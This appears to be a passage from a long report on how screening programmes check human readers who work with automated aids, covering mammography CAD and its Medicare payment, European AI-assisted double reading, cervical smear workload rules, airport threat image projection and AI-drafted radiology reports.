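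The separate payment for CAD ended in 2017, when the AMA deleted the CAD codes and wrote new mammogram codes that each cover the images "including CAD when performed" (AuntMinnie, *How to prepare for radiology coding changes in 2017*). Medicare delayed the new code numbers until January 2018 because of problems with its claims system (RACmonitor, *Radiology question for the week of January 23, 2017*, 2017), but it applied the new definitions to its existing codes in the meantime. Since 2017, a centre has earned the same for a mammogram with or without CAD.

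CAD lost its separate fee in 2017 because it had become routine. CPT Assistant's *CPT 2017 Radiology Code Changes* (2017) explains that the AMA was combining pairs of services that doctors performed together at least 75% of the time. There was also plenty of evidence against CAD by then, but that was not the AMA's reason for the change.

### Results in American clinics

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published an influential study of CAD in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared results before and after seven of 43 facilities installed CAD, using 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published a larger study of 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalled for more tests, and specificity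 is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

| Measure | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance, but the fall in specificity was unlikely to be. The fall meant 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. In Lehman's study, false alarms did not increase. Radiologists recalled 8.7% of women when they used CAD and 9.1% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found no more cancers overall with CAD, but slightly more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts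 that may or may not become dangerous.

Lehman and colleagues also looked separately at the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. These radiologists were less likely to catch a cancer when they used CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers alone would find about 78% with the software, with a confidence interval from about 67% to almost 87%.

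This is the most worrying result about CAD, because it compares the same radiologists' readings with and without it. However, the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD. The 107 radiologists used CAD for 88% of their readings, and the other 12% may have come from different clinics or periods. The researchers adjusted for the woman's age, her race or ethnicity and the time since her last mammogram, but other differences could remain.

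If CAD did lower sensitivity, radiologists may have relaxed where the software had put no mark. Dratsch's experiment with invented suggestions shows that radiologists reading mammograms can be swayed in this way. Or the marks may have been wrong so often that radiologists learned to dismiss them. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 test of 120 mammograms, found that the software made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary mammograms would carry about 2,800 marks, with perhaps ten of them on the five or so cancers. We cannot tell from comparing results with and without CAD which explanation is right, or how many radiologists read the images before switching on the marks.

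### What CAD's defenders replied

Some of the evidence for CAD comes from the same 2003 test. It used mammograms from 31 women whose scans radiologists had called normal but who developed cancer before their next screening. Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without CAD. They found the cancer in 32% of readings without CAD and 42% with it, but they also recalled more of the women without cancer (24% with CAD, up from 17%). The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers classed as outright misses by the original radiologists.

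In other favourable studies, radiologists recorded one reading before they saw CAD's marks and another afterwards. In that design CAD can hardly do worse than the radiologist alone, because the first reading is already on record. Such studies measure what CAD adds when radiologists follow the intended order, but they can't show whether radiologists in a busy clinic follow it, or whether their first reading becomes less careful because they know they will see the marks next.

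Defenders also objected that Fenton had studied film mammograms, early software, few facilities with CAD and radiologists who were still learning to use it. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues argued that CAD would become increasingly important but that its designers had neglected some important issues. Lehman's study answered several of the objections to Fenton's work. All its mammograms were digital, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. It also compared the same radiologists with and without CAD, which addressed the objection that better or worse readers might have chosen to use it. In a commentary summarised in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), Fenton then called for Medicare to stop covering CAD.

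The objection about old software has held up better. Newer systems learn from very large collections of mammograms and perform much better. In AI-STREAM, a study within Korea's national screening programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, and recalls did not rise significantly. The American results are therefore poor evidence about what current AI can find, but they are better evidence about payment, since Medicare paid for CAD on most mammograms for years without requiring anyone to show that the second look took place.

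### Two radiologists and a conference

European guidelines call for two breast radiologists to read each screening mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012). That review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, found too little good evidence to say whether one radiologist using the CAD of the time would be as accurate as two radiologists.

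Independence is what makes the second reading valuable. Suppose each radiologist misses 20 of every 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about four. If the second radiologist just copies the first, the pair still misses 20. Real pairs fall somewhere in between, because a faint cancer is hard for everyone to see. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. (Some of the others would have been invisible on the mammogram, or would have grown afterwards.)

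Two readers also raise more false alarms than one, so programmes need a way to settle disagreements. In Germany, if either reader suspects cancer, the case goes to a consensus conference, where both readers discuss it with at least one head radiologist. The woman is recalled for more tests only if the conference still finds the case suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 German sites. About 11.8% of the mammograms went to a conference and 4.2% of the women were recalled, so the conferences cleared nearly two-thirds of the cases they discussed.

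This arrangement also tests the readers. When one radiologist calls a mammogram normal and the other finds a cancer in it, the programme learns of a real miss within weeks, much as it would from a planted case. The reader who missed the cancer has to discuss it with colleagues at the conference. This comes closer to holding readers accountable for accuracy than a small risk of a lawsuit years later. But a reader who knows that someone else will look might take less care.

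Sweden and Germany also fund breast screening differently from the United States. Swedish regions pay for it mostly out of taxes, and Germany's statutory health insurers pay for the German programme. In both countries the second reading is part of the service, whether or not it finds anything new. Under Medicare's one-interpretation rule, an American centre that had a second radiologist read a mammogram in 2003 would generally have collected nothing extra, while a centre that bought CAD could collect another $19.13 per Medicare patient. European radiologists still face pressure to read quickly, especially where they earn a fee for each case.

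A second human reading also requires more of radiologists' time. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging, reports that radiologist shortages make double reading hard to sustain in several countries. European researchers have therefore tested whether AI could do one of the readings or decide which women need two.

### Sweden: AI decides who gets two readers

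The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

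*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. If every mammogram normally gets two readings, only about 12% of the women in the AI group still had two readers.

The final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. These are the best available measure of what the readers missed, although some grow too fast for any reader to have caught. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these figures:

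| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed mainly to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers detected at screening but only about 0.2 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing and would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused harm.

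MASAI is strong evidence that software and radiologists together work at least as well as two radiologists without software. It is much weaker evidence of how carefully the radiologists worked. Most women in the AI group had a single reader who could see the AI's assessment, and the published results don't show how often that reader caught an AI error. When two radiologists read a high-risk mammogram, both could see the same AI marks, which makes their mistakes less independent. A good enough AI could have produced the same improvement even if the radiologists had become somewhat less careful.

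In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and the AI could send a case to the consensus conference by itself. One radiologist plus AI detected about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. Because the AI could not have influenced the radiologist's first reading, the study is a cleaner test of the software as a second reader. It also shows that a programme can replace one radiologist's reading without showing the remaining radiologist the AI's results first.

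### Germany: a tag before the reading and an alert after it

The German PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, shows more about how radiologists used the AI. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use viewing software from Vara, a company that took part in the study. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI group included the women whose mammograms at least one of the two had read with Vara's viewer.

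The viewer tagged mammograms that looked clearly unsuspicious as "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for those that looked highly suspicious. If the radiologist called one of these normal, the safety net then showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. CAD's designers intended a similar order, but here the software enforced it. The first reading was not entirely independent, though, because a missing "normal" tag was already a small hint.

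After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were about the same. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the difference depends on the adjustment. It was needed because some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged "normal" and their old software for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. Several tests of the correction gave similar results, but radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Figures for interval cancers were not yet available.

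Radiologists' responses to the safety-net alerts come closest to a direct measure of scrutiny. The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times, or 48%. Those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which would account for most of the adjusted gain. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, so they were not simply accepting the software's suggestions. Researchers won't know whether those rejections were right until they learn which of the women later developed cancer. The median reading time for cases with an alert was 99 seconds.

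Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the "normal" tag and 30 seconds on mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. The difference could be because normal mammograms are usually quicker to read, rather than because of careless reading, and Eisemann and colleagues couldn't time the control group. But they suggest that the tag may reduce false alarms through automation bias. The same bias could make a radiologist overlook a cancer on a mammogram that the AI had tagged as normal.

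The published counts give some reason to worry that the AI's "normal" tag made cancers easier to miss. In the AI group, screening found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with the tag, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where the AI also classed mammograms as normal but the radiologists' viewers did not show the tag, screening found 25 cancers among 107,164 such mammograms, or 2.3 per 10,000. The comparison is rough because the groups were not randomly assigned, and the gap is at the edge of what chance could produce. Radiologists who used the tag also sent slightly more of these mammograms to a conference (5.2% against 5.1%), so they had not stopped raising suspicions.

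Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI classed as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower and the detection rate 16.7% higher. When people read everything, the detection rate was 17.6% higher. By this estimate, most of the benefit came from the AI's alerts and very little from human checks of its "normal" results.

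Those checks found 20 cancers, or one in about 7,700 mammograms. At the average of 39 seconds per mammogram, a radiologist would need about 84 hours to find one. If the radiologist's time is worth $5 a minute, each reading costs $3.25, and doing it saves the radiologist money only if a missed cancer would cost him or her more than about $25,000 on average.

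## Cervical smears and airport bags: workload limits and tests of the reader

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix that a laboratory puts on a glass slide and examines for cancer and the changes that precede it. In the United States, a technician called a cytotechnologist, or screener, usually looks at the slide first. A doctor must confirm anything suspicious, but the laboratory can report a smear as normal based on the screener's reading alone. Most smears, like most mammograms, are normal, so a screener who rushes will still be right nearly all the time. A screener who misses an abnormality may not hear about it for years.

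### Piecework and the 1988 law

In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by smears that laboratories had wrongly called normal. Birdsong (2012), a presentation to a federal advisory committee, reports that screeners in some of these laboratories read 200 or more slides a day by microscope, without software. California law barred laboratories from asking a screener to read more than 75 slides a day, but it did not stop screeners from volunteering to read more. *Pap Smears* (Los Angeles Times, May 1988) reported that many laboratories got around the limit by paying per slide.

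Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) later that year. *Past now present with*, in the pathologists' magazine CAP Today, traces the law to the *Journal*'s reporting. Detailed rules followed in the early 1990s. Between 1992 and 1994, according to the CDC, regulators closed ten cytology laboratories as a threat to public health, less than 1% of those certified.

The main rules are now in section 493.1274 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR:

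- Daily limit: nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory, or read 100 in less than an eight-hour day. Someone who reads for four hours may examine 50. Laboratories must not use the limit as a performance target.
- Individual limit: a supervising doctor sets a maximum for each screener, based on checks of that screener's work, and reassesses it at least every six months.
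- Rescreening: a supervisor or experienced screener re-examines at least 10% of the cervical smears that screeners called normal, before the laboratory reports those results. The sample is random but must include some women at higher risk.
- Looking back: when a smear shows cancer or a high-grade lesion (an advanced precancerous change), the laboratory re-examines any normal smears from the same woman that it still has from the past five years.

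The rules don't mention pay, but the daily limit includes slides that a screener volunteers to read, which closes the Californian loophole. The limit allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an FDA official, attributes the limit of 100 to expert consensus, and Birdsong notes that no robust data supported it. The limit prevents the worst haste, but a screener can comply with it and still read 60 slides a day carelessly.

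Rescreening looks for actual errors but finds few. Suppose a screener reads 80 slides a day for 120 days, 5% of them are abnormal and the screener misses a fifth of those. The screener would then miss 96 abnormal smears in about six months, and a random 10% sample would contain about ten of them. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) cites an estimate that rescreening catches only 30% of errors, so the supervisor would learn of about three of the ten. A screener who missed half as many smears would have one or two known errors, so the supervisor could hardly tell the two screeners apart.

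A laboratory can also fail to find errors because its second readers are hurrying too. Gill (2012), a comment to the same advisory committee, describes a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 smears in three months and reported no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. Gill treats this as a sign of self-delusion in a culture of high output. Reviewing a patient's old smears is a better way to find real misses, since the reader knows that she now has a serious abnormality. But the review comes too late to help her avoid the abnormality, and knowing about it can make a faint change in an old smear look more obvious than it was.

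### The annual test

Federal rules also require an annual test for everyone who reads cervical smears. The eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* gives readers two hours to examine ten slides and sets a pass mark of 90%. Anyone who fails must retake the test within 45 days. After a second failure, the reader needs extra training, and someone else must re-examine all the reader's slides until he or she passes a 20-slide test. A reader who fails that test must stop examining smears and complete at least 35 hours of education before trying again. Readers can repeat this cycle, according to CAP Today's *Onboarding in gyn and nongyn cytopathology*, so a third failure doesn't necessarily end a career. Missing one high-grade lesion or cancer meant automatic failure, according to *Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009), a note from the billing company XIFIN.

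The test gives readers 12 minutes per slide, two and a half times the average for someone reading the daily maximum, and they know they are being tested. It therefore measures how well they read when they are trying hard, which may be quite different from how well they read the ninetieth slide of an ordinary day. Ten slides are also too few for a precise result. If every slide counted equally, a reader who is right 95% of the time would fail about one test in twelve, while a reader who is right only 80% of the time would pass 38% of tests.

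### Software that chooses where to look

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to examine. A rival system, FocalPoint, picks ten. The screener must review the whole slide if any field looks abnormal, but can otherwise report it as normal without looking at the rest.

Screeners could read slides much faster this way, and the FDA allowed them to read up to 200 a day. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that no screener had read as many slides in a day as the highest figures reported in the ThinPrep trial. The highest average, 230 slides a day, was projected to eight hours from the work of a screener who worked only 4.5 hours a day. The highest daily figure, 320, was the best hourly rate multiplied by eight.

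Laboratories then counted these slides in different ways, so in 2010 the FDA set out a standard method in *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, one if the screener reviews the whole slide by hand, and one and a half if the screener does both. The total must not exceed 100. The table shows one of the FDA's example days, with the time each kind of work would get at 4.8 minutes per counted slide.

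| Work | Slides | Weight | Counted slides | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional smears, reviewed in full | 15 | 1 | 15 | 72 |
| Liquid-based smears, reviewed in full | 20 | 1 | 20 | 96 |
| Selected fields only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 144 |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 144 |
| Total | 115 | | 95 | 456 |

For a screener who uses only the imaging system, let r be the share of slides that get a full review. The average slide then counts as 0.5(1 − r) + 1.5r = 0.5 + r, and the daily maximum is 100/(0.5 + r). The maximum is 143 slides if the screener reviews 20% in full and 200 if the screener reviews none in full. A screener under pressure to read more slides can therefore raise the legal maximum by finding fewer slides suspicious.

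### What happens when screeners speed up

Elsheikh and colleagues had three screeners read 9,667 smears with the ThinPrep system over eight weeks. They worked first at their usual speed, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally towards a goal about 15% above that. Other screeners re-read every slide. The last row of the table applies the FDA's counting method to the results.

| Measure | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
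|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides reviewed in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Counted slides per day | 66 | 83 |

Based on the counts for individual screeners, the abnormal rate in the fastest phase was 8.6% instead of 8.3%, but the fall is unlikely to be due to chance with either figure. The evidence on known misses is weaker because it rests on only 11 errors in the first phase and 21 in the last (P = 0.08). The phases also came in a fixed order, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the result. Still, the screeners' accounts are consistent with the results. Nobody had given them a quota, but they had set one for themselves, and they told the researchers that they had stopped looking outside the selected fields, treated subtle changes as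 normal and thought less about the patients.

Even in the fastest phase, they used only 83 of the 100 slides the federal limit permits, so the limit would not have slowed them down.

Elsheikh (2015) explains the stricter limits that the American Society of Cytopathology recommended for image-assisted screening in 2011. A laboratory's screeners should average no more than 70 counted slides a day and spend no more than seven hours a day screening. They should fully review at least 15% of imaged slides, or twice the share that turn out abnormal, whichever is greater. With 20% full review, 70 counted slides come to 100 actual slides. The minimum for full reviews counteracts the incentive in the FDA's formula, although screeners could meet it by picking slides at random. Most major professional societies endorsed the recommendations, but the federal maximum is still 100 counted slides a day.

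Elsheikh also reports that most missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the fields the software selected. In those cases, the screener had not recognised the abnormal cells. Requiring someone to look at the software's selection therefore doesn't ensure that they will recognise an abnormality in it.

Gutierrez proposed giving each screener their own weights for the different kinds of review, updated every few weeks from recent work. This would allow for real differences in speed, but if the weights followed reading times alone, a screener who rushed would earn a higher limit. Keeping the weights within a set range, as Gutierrez suggested, would limit this problem. New York has been stricter than the federal government, limiting screeners to 80 cervical smears a day, with exceptions of up to 96 for those who are accurate and experienced. In August 2026 it proposed a general limit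 of 100, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026).

The half-slide count now also applies to newer AI. Hologic's Genius system scans the whole slide and shows the screener a gallery of the most suspicious cells. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* allows up to 200 of these reviews a day. In Hologic's study, readers using the system caught 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers, compared with 74.0% by microscope, but also raised more false alarms. The 12 screeners' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the faster screeners were no less accurate.

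That last result is compatible with Elsheikh and colleagues' findings, since a naturally fast screener may be excellent even if a slower one gets worse when hurried. Hologic's screeners did not work on the study full-time, so the study did not test a full day of 200 cases. Between 31% and 39% of its slides were abnormal, about three or four times the share in the laboratory where Elsheikh's screeners worked. Hologic's sales page, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, advertises the half-slide count as a way to increase "workload potential".

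### Paying for machine-assisted smears

CPT has separate codes for liquid-based smears screened by hand (88142) and those screened automatically, then rescreened or reviewed by a person (88175). In recent years Medicare has paid roughly $20 for the first and $27 for the second, and it has parallel codes for routine screening. The laboratory gets the same $27 whether its screener looks only at the selected fields or goes on to review the whole slide, even though a full review uses three times as much of the screener's daily limit.

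Since 1999 Medicare has also paid a doctor separately for interpreting an outpatient's smear when the screener suspects an abnormality, as the College of American Pathologists' *HCFA Scuttles Pap Site* (1999) explains. The doctor gets the fee even if the smear turns out to be normal, so the doctor has no financial reason to confirm the screener's suspicion. But the fee covers only smears the screener flagged, and the dangerous errors are among those the screener called normal. The College of American Pathologists' *CAP Applauds Congressional Action* (1999) argued that low federal payments had already moved smears from local laboratories to large regional ones that could read them cheaply in volume.

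### Planted threats in airport X-rays

In 2010 Renshaw and Elsheikh proposed slipping known abnormal slides into routine work to measure how many a screener catches, according to CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*. Federal rules on cervical smears do not require this, but airports have used the same idea since the late 1990s.

The airport version is called threat image projection. Software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees a threat presses a button. If the threat was planted, the machine displays a message and removes the image, and the screener checks the bag again for real threats. The machine also displays a message if the screener misses a planted threat. The system records which threat it showed, whether the screener caught it and, typically, how long the decision took. Supervisors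 can then compare results across screeners, times of day and kinds of weapon.

Unlike the test for smear readers, planting threats in bags measures detection during ordinary work, when the screener doesn't know which bag is the test. It is less useful for measuring false alarms, because when a screener stops a bag with no planted threat, someone has to search it to find out whether the alarm was a mistake or a sensible response to an odd-looking object.

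### Why people miss rare targets

Planting threats also makes them less rare for screeners. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, found 6,737 guns in 2023, or about eight per million passengers. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and others later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

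One possible explanation for why people miss rare targets was that, after answering "no" hundreds of times in a row, they start pressing the button automatically. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let volunteers correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. But in later experiments with harder images, people still missed many targets even when they could correct themselves, so automatic responses explain only part of the effect.

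The effect also appears in medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. They knew the second session was a study, which may have made them more careful, but readers in most tests of medical AI also know they are being studied. In a related experiment, cytologists missed more abnormal smears when such smears were rare. Hologic's study, in which about a third of the slides were abnormal, may therefore have overestimated how many abnormalities screeners will catch in practice.

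In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded that rarity mostly changes how much evidence people want before they say "yes", and has little effect on how well they can tell targets from other things. This matters for planted cases because a reader who becomes more willing to say "yes" will also raise more false alarms. Suppose, in a standard model of detection, that cancers look on average 2.5 standard deviations more suspicious than normal mammograms. A radiologist who misses 30% of cancers would then recall about 24 of every 1,000 healthy women. To miss only 12%, the same radiologist would have to recall about 93.

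In the same experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. The volunteers then kept using a better threshold during longer periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback. A hospital could start each shift with a few minutes of similar practice on known cases, although we can't tell from a laboratory task how long the benefit would last in a clinic.

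### Objections to planted cases

Screeners may learn to recognise the fakes, because images from a small library recur and an added image can have odd edges or sit in an impossible position in the bag. A high score may then show only that the screener knows the library. The usual answer is to use more images and replace them regularly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the TSA was using an expanded library of about 2,400 images. Testers can also carry mock weapons through checkpoints. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got banned items past American screeners in 67 of 70 such tests. The results show that planted images had not made checkpoints reliable, but they don't measure how well screeners read X-rays, because the tests also covered body scanners and pat-downs.

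Planted threats also interrupt work. American officials stopped planting them immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they feared delays and panic if screeners mistook a planted threat for a real one. But if one bag in a hundred has a planted threat, fakes outnumber real guns by more than a thousand to one, so a screener who sees a gun could reasonably guess that it is a test. Airports therefore require the same response to every threat, and screeners learn which ones are fake only from the machine.

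Hospitals would have to take more care than airports. A planted scan needs a fictional patient, and somebody must remove the scan before it leads to a phone call, a bill or a biopsy. It should also come with a wrong AI result, because a planted cancer that the AI has correctly marked doesn't show whether the radiologist would catch an AI error. The wrong results should resemble the AI's real mistakes, which the hospital may know little about.

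Measuring a radiologist's catch rate precisely also takes a long time, because a hospital needs roughly 100 planted cases to estimate it to within about ten percentage points. If it plants one in every 100 scans and the radiologist reads 50 scans a day, that takes 200 working days. A department could get an average for ten radiologists in 20 days, but an average can hide one radiologist who signs everything unread. Looking at each radiologist's results separately would make that one much easier to spot. Each radiologist would see ten planted errors in 20 working days, and someone who catches half of the AI's errors has only about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten.

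## Radiology reports drafted by AI and signed by radiologists paid per report

In breast and smear screening, software points to places on an image and a person decides what they show. Newer radiology software also writes the report. The radiologist checks, edits and signs the draft, and Medicare pays the same fee as for a report dictated from scratch. The developers furthest along with the FDA have started with chest X-rays. An ordinary chest X-ray is only one or two images, so dictating the report can take up much of the reading time, and a good draft could save much of that time.

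### From image to signature

Radiologists normally look at the image, compare it with earlier ones, dictate their findings into speech-recognition software, correct the text and sign it. A drafting system does some of this before the radiologist opens the case:

1. The hospital's image archive sends the software a copy of the X-ray. Some systems also receive earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history.
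2. A vision language model turns the image into numbers and generates a report from them, a few letters or a word at a time. Developers train such models on large collections of images paired with the reports that radiologists wrote about them.
3. The reporting system places the text in the radiologist's usual template.
4. The radiologist opens the image and the draft, makes changes and signs.

Cognita CXR gives an initial assessment of the whole chest X-ray and drafts a report for the radiologist to finalise (Hall 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc's rival product, First Read, also drafts report text from chest X-rays. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told STAT News that radiologists would check and edit the draft's statements instead of dictating whole reports (Palmer 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in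 radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

Unlike software that marks images, a drafting system can turn a missed finding into a false statement in the report. If detection software misses a collapsed lung, it leaves the spot unmarked, and the radiologist still has to decide what to write about the lungs. A drafting system that misses the same collapse may write "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung), and the radiologist then has to notice and delete a false sentence among a dozen true ones. The draft is also ready before the radiologist looks at the image, so the radiologist makes no independent first reading unless the hospital hides the draft until they have recorded some findings.

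### Designation, authorisation and research use

The FDA gave breakthrough designations to Cognita CXR in March 2026 and to First Read in June. Palmer explains that the designation gives a company more regular contact with the agency, priority review and, where appropriate, flexible trial design. It does not allow the company to sell the product. First Read's designation covers only its use to detect and describe four life-threatening findings. The FDA does not usually explain why a device qualified.

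A third developer, Harrison.ai, announced an FDA breakthrough device designation for its drafting software in late November. The company's statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says that the software is for investigational use only and that 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. That would be about 200 of the nearly 1,300 products in the programme.

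But radiologists are already using these systems on patients. As of June, practices belonging to Radiology Partners, a large American radiology company, and some of Aidoc's customers were using them in studies approved by institutional review boards, the committees that oversee research on people. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, planned to begin testing First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units in July.

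Companies can't yet sell software that goes straight from image to report text, but they can sell tools that draft reports from other models' findings. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a commercial product that collects findings from AI models chosen by the radiology practice and turns them into a draft in the radiologist's template. The FDA does clear models that supply such findings. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September the agency cleared DeepHealth's software for detecting and locating suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologist who signs the report can therefore face much the same task, checking prose written by software, whether or not the FDA has authorised a product that drafts reports directly from images.

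In June the FDA had not yet said how it would regulate generative AI, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. Regulation is difficult in large part because AI-drafted reports are hard to test. A company can test a tool that looks for one condition on a few hundred scans with and without that condition. But a draft can mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier images, and Blankemeier told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. If the FDA authorises a system after tests of only the most common and most dangerous findings, patients with other findings will depend on the radiologist to catch the system's errors.

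### Measured effects on speed and errors

Most of the published figures for these products come from their developers. Radiologists using Cognita CXR read X-rays 18% more efficiently and detected 16% to 65% more of certain findings, according to an internal validation reported in AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*. If 18% more efficient means 18% more X-rays an hour, each X-ray takes about 15% less time. Cognita belongs to a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, so the company that reported these gains has a financial interest in faster reading.

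Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study (confidence interval 43% to 54%). In a separate internal test, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The effect on patients also depends on which abnormalities the drafts leave out, so the 63% figure is not a full measure of safety.

Suppose 100 X-rays each show one abnormality, and a radiologist working alone would find 90 of them. The AI drafts include six of the ten the radiologist would miss, but only 79 of the 90 the radiologist would find, for a total of 85.

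- A radiologist who adds everything missing from the draft that he or she would have found alone reports 96.
- A radiologist who signs the draft unread reports 85, which is worse than working without it.
- A radiologist who accepts the draft's findings but looks less carefully for others has to find at least five of the 11 that the draft left out to match the original 90.

The dermatologists in Chanda's study kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 decisions in which the AI was wrong. At that rate, the radiologist would find seven of the 11 and report 92 abnormalities, a small improvement. But those dermatologists had written down their own answers first, so a radiologist who starts from the draft might do worse.

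Academic studies have mostly found smaller time savings than Harrison.ai's. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang et al., 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays reported with AI drafts at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in Illinois, with the same number reported without them. Reporting took an average of 160 seconds with the drafts and 189 seconds without. Other radiologists reviewed a sample of 800 reports and found no significant difference in accuracy. Because the study covered ordinary clinical work, it is better evidence about speed than a laboratory test. However, the researchers had built the model themselves, and a sample of 800 reports could easily miss a difference in rare but serious errors.

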